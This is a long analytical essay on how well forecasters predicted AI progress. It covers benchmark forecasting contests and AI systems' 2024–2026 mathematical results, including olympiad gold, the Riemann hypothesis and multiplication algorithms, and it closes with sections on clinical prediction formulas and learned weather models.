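$$1 - 0.9^4 - 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^3 \approx 0.05$$

This isn't a very small number, and the results were not really independent, because the same advances in language models raised both MATH and MMLU scores. But counting misses ignores their size. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters thought any MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The actual score was about 38 points above their central forecast, five times as far from it as the 20% mark.

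The announcement date made the miss look even worse. The record came from Minerva, a Google model trained on a large amount of mathematical text, and Google announced it on the last day that counted for the 2022 question. If Google had announced it a day later, the official record for 2022 would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been slightly too high. The miss would instead have been on the 2023 question, where the forecast was 21%.

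Poor incentives could help explain the misses, since the prizes came to only about $20 per person for each question. Hypermind also limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may account for the MMLU miss but probably not the MATH one. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a forecast of MATH performance in 2026, with no such limit. Four years before that date, Minerva's score was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast.

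The forecasters seem to have read too much into the low starting score. When they answered, hardly anyone had tried to do well on MATH. The published results came from models that did not write out their working or choose the most common answer from several attempts, two techniques that soon raised scores greatly. The best score on LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, had already risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Because a new test that few people have worked on resembles computer Go before DeepMind, the forecasters would have been wiser to give a wide probability distribution.

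*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that AI experts underestimated progress as well. They probably did, but the contest did not measure this, because researchers had not registered their own forecasts in 2021. The main evidence comes from Steinhardt, who said the Hypermind forecasts for MATH predicted faster progress than he would have expected, and who thought most of his colleagues expected less progress than he did.

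Steinhardt registered forecasts in July 2022 and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. Metaculus did about equally well. Hypermind's forecasts were reasonable on MATH but again much too low on MMLU. Two results are too few to establish anyone's skill, but they show that a person who had just seen the Minerva result could forecast the next year fairly well.

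### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger comparison, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. They forecast first alone, then in teams, where they tried to persuade one another.

The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours a week over several months. Because many questions ran to 2050 or 2100, the organisers also tested bonuses for people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A commenter on the announcement noted that 51%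 of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability each group assigned to the benchmark results that later occurred. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Experts |
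|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

These appear to be the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, they make both groups look worse than they were, because even an ideal forecaster would average only 50% on this measure. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY is therefore close to ideal, and their other two forecasts were only moderately low. One result in five should fall in the top fifth of a good distribution, but all three fell roughly in the top fifth of the superforecasters' distributions or higher. If the results were independent, that would happen less than 1% of the time, though here too the same models drove all three.

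The superforecasters were slow to account for Minerva's result. In the first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, although Minerva reached 50% at about the time they were answering. Steinhardt thinks some may have run out of time, and that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about the result. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the later stages, but not by enough. One participant cited the Hypermind misses as a warning.

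Low spending forecasts may have contributed, since people who expect developers to spend little have a reason to expect slow improvement. Both groups predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost roughly $100 million to $180 million, while a post on Planned Obsolescence predicted that one would pass $1 billion by 2025. A commenter on that post found that the experts had started with much higher spending forecasts and lowered them after discussion, so the debate seems to have made them less accurate on this question. On existential risks, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side changed the other's views much in four months.

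Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI questions, but not across the tournament as a whole. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and on these superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

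The forecasts about climate technology help explain the tie. The experts expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. They expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did on both these questions and the AI benchmarks, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

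Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly, so cautious forecasts were usually more accurate. The superforecasters' caution was probably a good general habit that failed on language models. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

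### Forecasts before and after o3

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress during 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Some answered before and others after 20 December, when OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and reported that it had solved about 25% of FrontierMath.

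Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the forecasts with the results. RE-Bench, which covers machine-learning research, uses a scale where 1 matches a solution by human experts, rather than percentages.

| Benchmark | Best score known at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
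| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The pooled median FrontierMath forecast of 40% nearly matched the final result, partly because of how many people happened to answer before and after o3. The median before o3 was roughly 10%, about 30 points below the result, and the median after o3 was roughly 50%, about 10 points above it.

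The best known score had risen by about 22 points, but the median forecast rose by about 40 because the later respondents also expected faster progress from then on. They expected about 26 more points within the year, whereas the earlier group had expected only about eight from the old starting point. The actual gain after o3 was about 17, so the later forecast was somewhat too high but much closer to the result than the earlier one.

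Part of the overshoot may be because o3 was measured differently. OpenAI tested o3 itself, while Epoch AI's runs decided the final result, and o3's best score in those runs was 18.7%. Someone who started from that lower figure and expected the same gain would have forecast about 45% instead of 50%.

Opinion seems to have followed a similar course on Metaculus, where a few people answered the same question. An early estimate from 15 forecasters was 65.7% (*AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*), and the last estimate, from 22 forecasters, was 42.4% (*What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025*).

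The o3 announcement probably caused most of the 40-point change, since the median forecast before it was below the score o3 had reached. But different people answered before and after the announcement, and the later respondents may have been more optimistic anyway. Several well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts, which could have brought in followers with similar views. Only 353 people answered the FrontierMath question across the two periods. The organisers also updated the reference scores in the questionnaire partway through, so even later respondents who had missed the news saw different scores.

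The respondents were also unusual in how early they expected HLMI. Half expected it by 2030, whereas the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a date of 2047. Forecasters with later dates might have reacted less to o3, or might have needed to revise their forecasts more. Within this survey, however, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the benchmark results no more accurately than the rest.

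Respondents' stated uncertainty was much better calibrated than in 2021. For each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of their 80% intervals contained the result. Their worst miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to reach $16 billion. It reached $30.4 billion.

### Leaked questions and narrow tuning

Critics often object that benchmark scores overstate what models can do. Test questions may leak into the training data (contamination), so that a model reproduces answers it could not have worked out. Developers may also tune a model to one test without improving it much elsewhere.

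MATH was certainly exposed to leaks. Its problems come from past competitions, and *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) notes that many are on a public website. If a model has memorised a share $m$ of the answers and solves a share $a$ of the remaining problems, its score is

$$s = m + (1 - m)\,a$$

Some of the test problems probably leaked into Minerva's training data, but it would be surprising if this explained most of the jump from the old record of 6.9% to Minerva's 50.3%. If Minerva could solve only 6.9% of unseen problems, it would have had to memorise about 47% of the test to reach that score. Its extra mathematical text gave it more chances to memorise problems than earlier models had, but those models had also learned from the web, where the problems were already available, and they scored about 7%.

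Forecasters were asked to predict the score, not the ability behind it, so leakage doesn't excuse their errors. Anyone who believed that leaks and tuning inflate scores had a reason to forecast higher ones. Leakage matters more when people infer ability from a score, because a score that depends partly on memorized answers is weaker evidence of how a model will handle new problems.

Tuning explains the MATH results better than the MMLU results. The 2023 MATH record came from a version of GPT-4 with further training on mathematics, whereas GPT-4 set the MMLU record without special training. Steinhardt's rules forbade training on the test questions and excluded a result about 10 points higher on MATH. Forecasters sometimes anticipate tuning. Some AI Digest respondents forecast high scores on SWE-bench Verified because companies compete on it, and the median forecast turned out too high.

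Epoch AI kept most of FrontierMath private to prevent leaks, but OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see many of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. This is a good reason to distrust small differences in score between OpenAI's models and others. Models can also sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument without solving the problem properly.

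Errors in the test lowered scores. In May 2026, a review described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the corrected version fixed or removed 42%. If models got no credit for the faulty third, the highest possible score in 2025 was about 67%, and the winning 40.7% corresponds to about 61% of the sound problems. The respondents who forecast 50% or 60% after o3 may have judged the models quite well but missed because of errors in the answer key.

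The mathematical olympiad is a cleaner test, because its problems are new each year and cannot have leaked in advance. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to the gold-level result that AI systems achieved in July 2025. Both groups were further off on this question than on any of the three benchmarks.

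## Mathematics from olympiads to open problems, 2021–2026

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, have nine hours over two days to write full proofs for six problems. Each problem is worth seven points, and about one contestant in twelve wins gold.

### Forecasts of olympiad gold

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem in any IMO up to then. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold above 16%. If he won, he would receive "1 bit of epistemic credit", because his probability was at least twice Christiano's and log₂ 2 = 1.

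Christiano also wrote in advance that a win would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. That would double the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, a likelihood ratio of 2.

In the 2022 tournament, the experts were about as confident as Christiano and the superforecasters much less so, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

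| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Tournament experts | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | More than 16% | Below 0.71 |

In July 2024 two DeepMind programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points, one short of gold. A year later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems and scored 35, exactly the gold threshold. In 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had earned full marks, according to the news agency AFP. Seven of the 666 human contestants that year had perfect scores.

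Christiano gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the olympiad's hardest problem. That seems not to have happened. In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed, but Christiano's rules counted problem 3 as the hardest whenever it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as they were that year. AlphaProof did not solve problem 3. In 2025 both gold-level systems solved every problem except problem 6, the hardest, which is how many students win gold. One commenter had offered to bet that an AI was more likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold, since some kinds of problem are hard for people and easy for machines.

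### How AlphaProof learned

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so the proof is valid unless the kernel has a bug.

Proving a theorem in Lean is like playing a one-player game. The position is a list of goals still to prove, and a move is a "tactic", such as rewriting an equation or starting an induction. The player wins when no goals are left. Unlike a move in Go, a tactic may replace one goal with several. To prove that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$, induction creates one goal for the starting case and another for the step from $k$ to $k+1$. The player has to prove both, whereas in Go a player needs only one good move at each turn.

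DeepMind trained the program in stages:

1. A network learned from code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 steps in proofs that people had written in Lean.
2. A language model translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong, but a wrong translation is still a statement that the program can try to prove or disprove.
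3. The network proposed tactics and estimated how much of the proof remained, and a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's used both to look for proofs.
4. Lean checked the results, and the network trained on the successful proofs. This brought harder statements within reach.
5. For a contest problem that it could not solve directly, AlphaProof generated a large number of variants, trained on those, and returned to the original.

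This is close to AlphaZero's training, with Lean's proof check in place of a game's result. But AlphaProof started from human proofs, and people translated the contest problems into Lean. It also took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have four and a half hours for three problems.

The 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google were language models trained to reason at length. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the official time, and people graded the proofs. Harmonic reached the same score with proofs written in Lean. The ordinary-language results are more informative than AlphaProof's silver for forecasts about other fields, because legal and medical arguments have no equivalent of Lean.

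### Forecasts for open problems

An olympiad problem has a known solution that a gifted student can find in hours. In research, nobody may know whether a statement is true, or whether existing techniques can settle it. The best-known targets are the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each one, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one.

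Most forecasters expected AI to take decades to solve a problem of this kind. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054. That is slightly later than the 2050 date from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, so AlphaProof's silver medal had not brought the date forward.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 expert panel answered an easier question, whether AI would "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium problem by 2040. The median expert gave this 60%. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

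A model solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, 28 years before the researchers' median date. Benjamin Todd, who had argued that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, had given only a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. He later explained that he had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. That expectation was sensible, because exam scores had often overstated what models could do elsewhere.

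### From small improvements to a Millennium problem

The first research results were modest. AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system, uses a language model to write and improve programs that search for mathematical constructions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, said that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

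In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) calls this the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved.

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August. By 21 September it had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, at a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. One was the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the standard equations for fluids can break down, with smooth motion developing infinite speeds in a finite time. The model proved that they can. Human work had prepared the way, including a 2013 computer simulation by Thomas Hou and Guo Luo, described in Quanta Magazine, of a related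 breakdown in a cylinder. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, were working on a rival proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports rumours about the origins of OpenAI's proof and the company's denial of all the allegations.

### The October results

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds more results. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

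Among them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, a player gives each point in a network one of $k$ colours. Every link has a rule under which the colour at one end allows exactly one colour at the other. If a colouring can satisfy every rule, finding one is easy, because the player can pick a colour for one point, follow the links, and start again with another colour if that fails. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard once a few rules must fail. For any small $\varepsilon$ there is a number of colours for which it is NP-hard to distinguish

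$$\text{at least } 1-\varepsilon \text{ of the rules can hold} \quad\text{from}\quad \text{at most } \varepsilon \text{ of the rules can hold}$$

NP-hard problems are at least as hard as thousands of others for which nobody knows a fast method. The conjecture would set limits for many practical problems. For example, one standard method divides a network into two groups with at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links between them. If the conjecture holds, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

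Complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by her husband, Scott Aaronson, quotes her first impressions of the paper. She found it "horribly written" and impossible to read without AI help, with irrelevant citations and a recursive construction unlike any she knew. A Lean certificate supported the result, but apparently nobody understood the proof yet. Other experts had heard rumours of the proof in September. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how Dor Minzer of MIT and two colleagues hurried to publish their own milestone result before the proof appeared.

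Later that month, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Waves can focus intensely at one moment, and the conjecture limits how long they can stay focused. It also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. Human mathematicians had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and Kakeya in three dimensions in 2025. The proof by OpenAI's model covered every dimension, and a Lean version followed within a day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data".

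### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points where the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, these zeros all lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. Riemann thought the zeros in this strip all lie on its middle line, where the real part is ½.

If he was right, a simple formula predicts the number of primes up to $x$ with an error of at most about $\sqrt{x}\,\ln x/(8\pi)$. There are 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula's estimate would be off by at most about 1.1 million.

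In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The attempt raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, as Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* replied that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". This was a fair description of the mathematics, because a proof must cover every zero and raising the share need not lead to one. The result also showed how quickly the models were improving, which mattered more for a forecast.

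On 20 November, about three months later, Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

- The Lean statement of the hypothesis is correct. Experts had already examined it, because it was part of Mathlib, the standard library of Lean mathematics.
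- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem at the end of the code is exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- Several proof checkers accept the proof. They include two with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of these checks within hours. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 modules, all of which compiled.

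Alpöge steered the search towards a method Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler version of the hypothesis, and combined it with two newer ideas. Claude then supplied much of the technique, and Alpöge writes that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also drew on an argument in OpenAI's October release. By his timeline, the work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November.

Even the forecasts from that autumn were much too cautious. According to Williams, superforecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or people would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that the Metaculus forecast was around 2035 just before the announcement and had been in the 2040s as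 recently as July. He notes that many forecasters there don't update regularly, so active ones probably expected an earlier date, though not one close to 2026.

On one prediction market, the chance that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 then rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, asks whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Mowshowitz thought the earlier price had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

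### Multiplying numbers

The 2026 results on multiplication overturned a belief that experts had formed while improving the same algorithms for half a century. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two $n$-digit numbers need $n^2$ single-digit multiplications. Mathematicians believed for millennia that this was the fastest way, until a 23-year-old student found a faster one in 1960 (Murtagh, 2026, *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*).

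The student, Anatoly Karatsuba, split each number into two halves. If the numbers are $aB+b$ and $cB+d$, where $B$ is a power of ten, the school method needs four products: $ac$, $ad$, $bc$ and $bd$. Karatsuba saw that the middle two are needed only as a sum, and that

$$ad + bc = (a+b)(c+d) - ac - bd$$

Three products are therefore enough. Applying the trick again to each half reduces the total to about $n^{1.58}$.

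The Fourier transform saves more work. *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026) illustrates it with 1234 × 5678. The school method computes 16 digit products. Adding these up column by column, without carrying, gives 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying then turns these totals into 7,006,652. The Fourier method treats the digits as coefficients, so that 1234 becomes $x^3 + 2x^2 + 3x + 4$, and evaluates both polynomials at eight points. It multiplies the two values at each point, which takes eight products, and converts the results back into the seven column totals. It does all this with remainders after division by 337, which loses nothing because no column total can exceed 4 × 9² = 324.

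This saves work only if the conversions are cheap. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which splits a transform of $N$ values into two of half the size and joins them in about $N$ steps:

$$T(N) = 2\,T(N/2) + N, \quad\text{so}\quad T(N) \approx N\log_2 N$$

With 1,024 values there are ten rounds of splitting, which makes about 10,000 steps instead of a million.

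Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen used the fast Fourier transform in 1971 to multiply $n$-bit numbers in slightly more than $n \log n$ steps, and conjectured that $n \log n$ was the best possible. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached that figure in 2019, and most experts assumed that no faster method was possible.

OpenAI's October algorithm needs only about

$$n(\log n)^{1-\varepsilon}$$

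steps, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive number. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, calls this bound "utterly ridiculous", but also plausible. He adds that most of the other results in the release were "at least supposed to be true", and this one was not.

The gain is absurdly small. Aaronson gives the new exponent as 0.9999999999999, give or take some 9s, so $\varepsilon$ is around 10⁻¹³. For a number with a trillion bits, $\log_2 n$ is about 40, and the new factor saves

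$$1 - 40^{-\varepsilon} \approx \varepsilon \ln 40 \approx 4 \times 10^{-13}$$

of the work, or four parts in ten trillion. To halve the work, $\log n$ would have to reach 2 to the power of ten trillion, whereas the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Even these figures ignore the algorithm's large fixed costs. vitalik.eth calls such results "galactic", meaning that they would pay off only at sizes nobody will ever use.

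On 24 November OpenAI published a much larger improvement for the Fourier transform itself. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the minimum number of operations is about $N\sqrt{\log N}$, up to very small extra factors. For a million values, $\log_2 N$ is 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the formula suggests up to 4.5 times fewer operations. Phones and medical scanners won't necessarily run 4.5 times faster, because the formula leaves out constant factors and applies to an idealized circuit whose only operation is to form weighted sums. The result includes both an algorithm and a proof that no such circuit can do substantially better.

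### How well experts had guessed the answers

Mathematicians also use their judgement to guess which unproved statements are true, and the 2026 results test some of those guesses.

| Question | What experts mostly believed | What the models proved |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Riemann hypothesis true? | Yes | Yes |
| Is randomness useless to a computer with very little memory (L = BPL)? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the Unique Games Conjecture true? | Divided | Yes |
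| Does the hardest logical satisfiability problem need exponential time? | Yes | No |
| Is $n \log n$ the limit for multiplying integers? | Yes | No |
| What is the exponent for multiplying matrices? | 2 | 9/4 |

Results that overturn a common belief attract more attention, so this table probably makes experts look worse than they were. But they were badly wrong about some limits on algorithms.

The matrix exponent in the last row measures how quickly the work of multiplying two $n \times n$ grids of numbers grows with $n$. The school method gives 3. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?*, list the later records, which fell by only about 0.005 in 36 years, from 2.376 in 1990 to 2.371177 in August 2026. In October OpenAI's model used a different approach to lower the exponent by 0.121, to 9/4, and in November it proved that 9/4 is exact. Aaronson (2026),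 in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the answer was 2, and that he had never expected a proof of any limit above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP.

Fortnow and Gasarch discuss the temptation to think a bound is final because it looks neat. Neatness was a poor guide in these two cases, since a messier formula replaced $n \log n$ and a simple fraction replaced 2.371177.

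### Why mathematics suits learned systems

Mathematics is probably more like Go than any other long-refined skill outside games. The proof assistant Lean can check whether a proof is valid, much as the rules of Go determine who has won. A program can also practise on as many statements as its developers can generate, and a failed attempt harms nobody.

Checking also makes a language model's frequent mistakes much less serious. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) summarises work by George Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a language model proposed proof strategies and Lean checked each step. The system solved nine open Erdős problems. Even if only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, Lean can identify it, whereas a doctor has no comparable tool for finding the correct diagnosis among a thousand conflicting ones.

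But Lean cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended, or whether it is worth proving. People settled both questions for the Riemann hypothesis long ago.

The models also relied heavily on human mathematics. They had learned from the published literature, and Alpöge's proof derives from Stepanov's method. The search for elliptic curves of high rank shows this reliance especially clearly. An elliptic curve has an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, and drawing lines through a few known rational solutions often produces more. The rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite number. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. They used a technique that Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006, as Quanta Magazine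 reported in November in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*.

People still disagree about how much these achievements imply about other skills. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the Riemann proof was much stronger evidence than the earlier ones because people had named the problem in advance as a warning sign. With the earlier proofs, companies might have been reporting only the famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. He expected the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including designing better AI.

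Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky is right that a milestone named beforehand is better evidence, because nobody can choose it after seeing the results. But he also requires that success be testable, which excludes much of what doctors and wedding planners do. The proof should therefore raise expectations most for programming and chip design, where tests are quick and use few resources.

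### Solving problems and understanding them

On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They thought this harmed the field because a solution is only a proxy for understanding, which is the real goal.

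The argument is strongest for problems that mathematicians valued mainly for what a proof would teach them. In an interview that March, which Williams quotes, Tao said mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. When only people could solve such problems, a solution nearly always came with that understanding, but machine proofs do not reliably provide it. Moshkovitz could hardly read the proof of the conjecture she had spent years on, and a written-out version of the Riemann proof was more than 250,000 pages long.

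Some answers, however, are useful before anyone understands them. The many researchers who relied on the assumption that satisfiability needs exponential time have to reconsider that work whether or not they can follow the disproof. Understanding can also come later. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained one of the October results to other mathematicians three weeks after that result was released. Moshkovitz herself thought there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens", and OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to study its later proofs.

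Harvey sympathises with the mathematicians' sense of loss but does not blame the company. He argues that once such a system existed, results like these were bound to appear soon, whoever published them first. His argument is a good reason to doubt that the declaration could stop such results, but it does not address the complaint about how companies release them. Alpöge published his proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics in it, and says he will try to understand it.

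## Weather, medicine and forecasting, 2016–2026

A proof checker can show within hours whether a proof works, but doctors may wait years to learn whether they were right. Nobody can generate extra patients or elections for a program to practise on. Outcomes also depend partly on luck, so they are an unreliable measure of how good a forecast was.

### Simple formulas against clinicians

Psychologists had compared expert judgement with statistical formulas in such fields long before neural networks became useful. Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and a formula predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training or a return to prison. The formula did about as well as the clinicians, or better, in all but one study.

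A very simple formula can outperform clinicians. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes a study in which Lewis Goldberg gave 29 clinicians 861 patients' results from a personality questionnaire and asked whether each patient was neurotic or psychotic. Goldberg's rule adds three of the questionnaire's scores, subtracts two others, and classifies the patient as psychotic if the total is at least 45. The rule was right 70% of the time, while the average clinician was right 62% of the time and the best 67%. Clinicians who then made thousands of practice judgements, with the correct answers supplied, still did not match it.

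William Grove and colleagues collected 136 such comparisons in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Formulas and similar methods were clearly better in 63 studies, about equal in 65 and clearly worse in eight. On average they were about 10% more accurate, and the clinicians' experience made no consistent difference.

Consistency probably explains much of this, since a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts and people do not. Meehl also thought a person should do better when they know a relevant fact that the formula leaves out, for example that a man who goes to the cinema every Friday broke his leg on Thursday. Grove and Meehl later attributed the eight exceptions to luck and to clinicians having information that the formula lacked.

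So experts in these fields were much easier to overtake than Go champions, but the margin was far smaller. Goldberg's winning rule still misclassified about three patients in ten.

### How a learned model forecasts hurricanes

Weather is noisy, but forecasters get feedback within days and have detailed records going back decades. A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how the air in each box will change over the next few minutes. A supercomputer repeats this thousands of times to forecast two weeks ahead.

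A learned model uses patterns from past weather instead of those equations. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext model, described in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), starts from the current state of the global atmosphere, predicts the next state, and feeds that prediction back in until the forecast reaches 15 days. One forecast takes less than a minute on a single TPU.

Michigan Public (2025) writes that AI weather models "don't know anything about physics". The models aren't given the equations of physics, but the statement is a little misleading because they learn some physics indirectly from their training data. Most records of the past global atmosphere come from physical models, which fill the gaps between observations.

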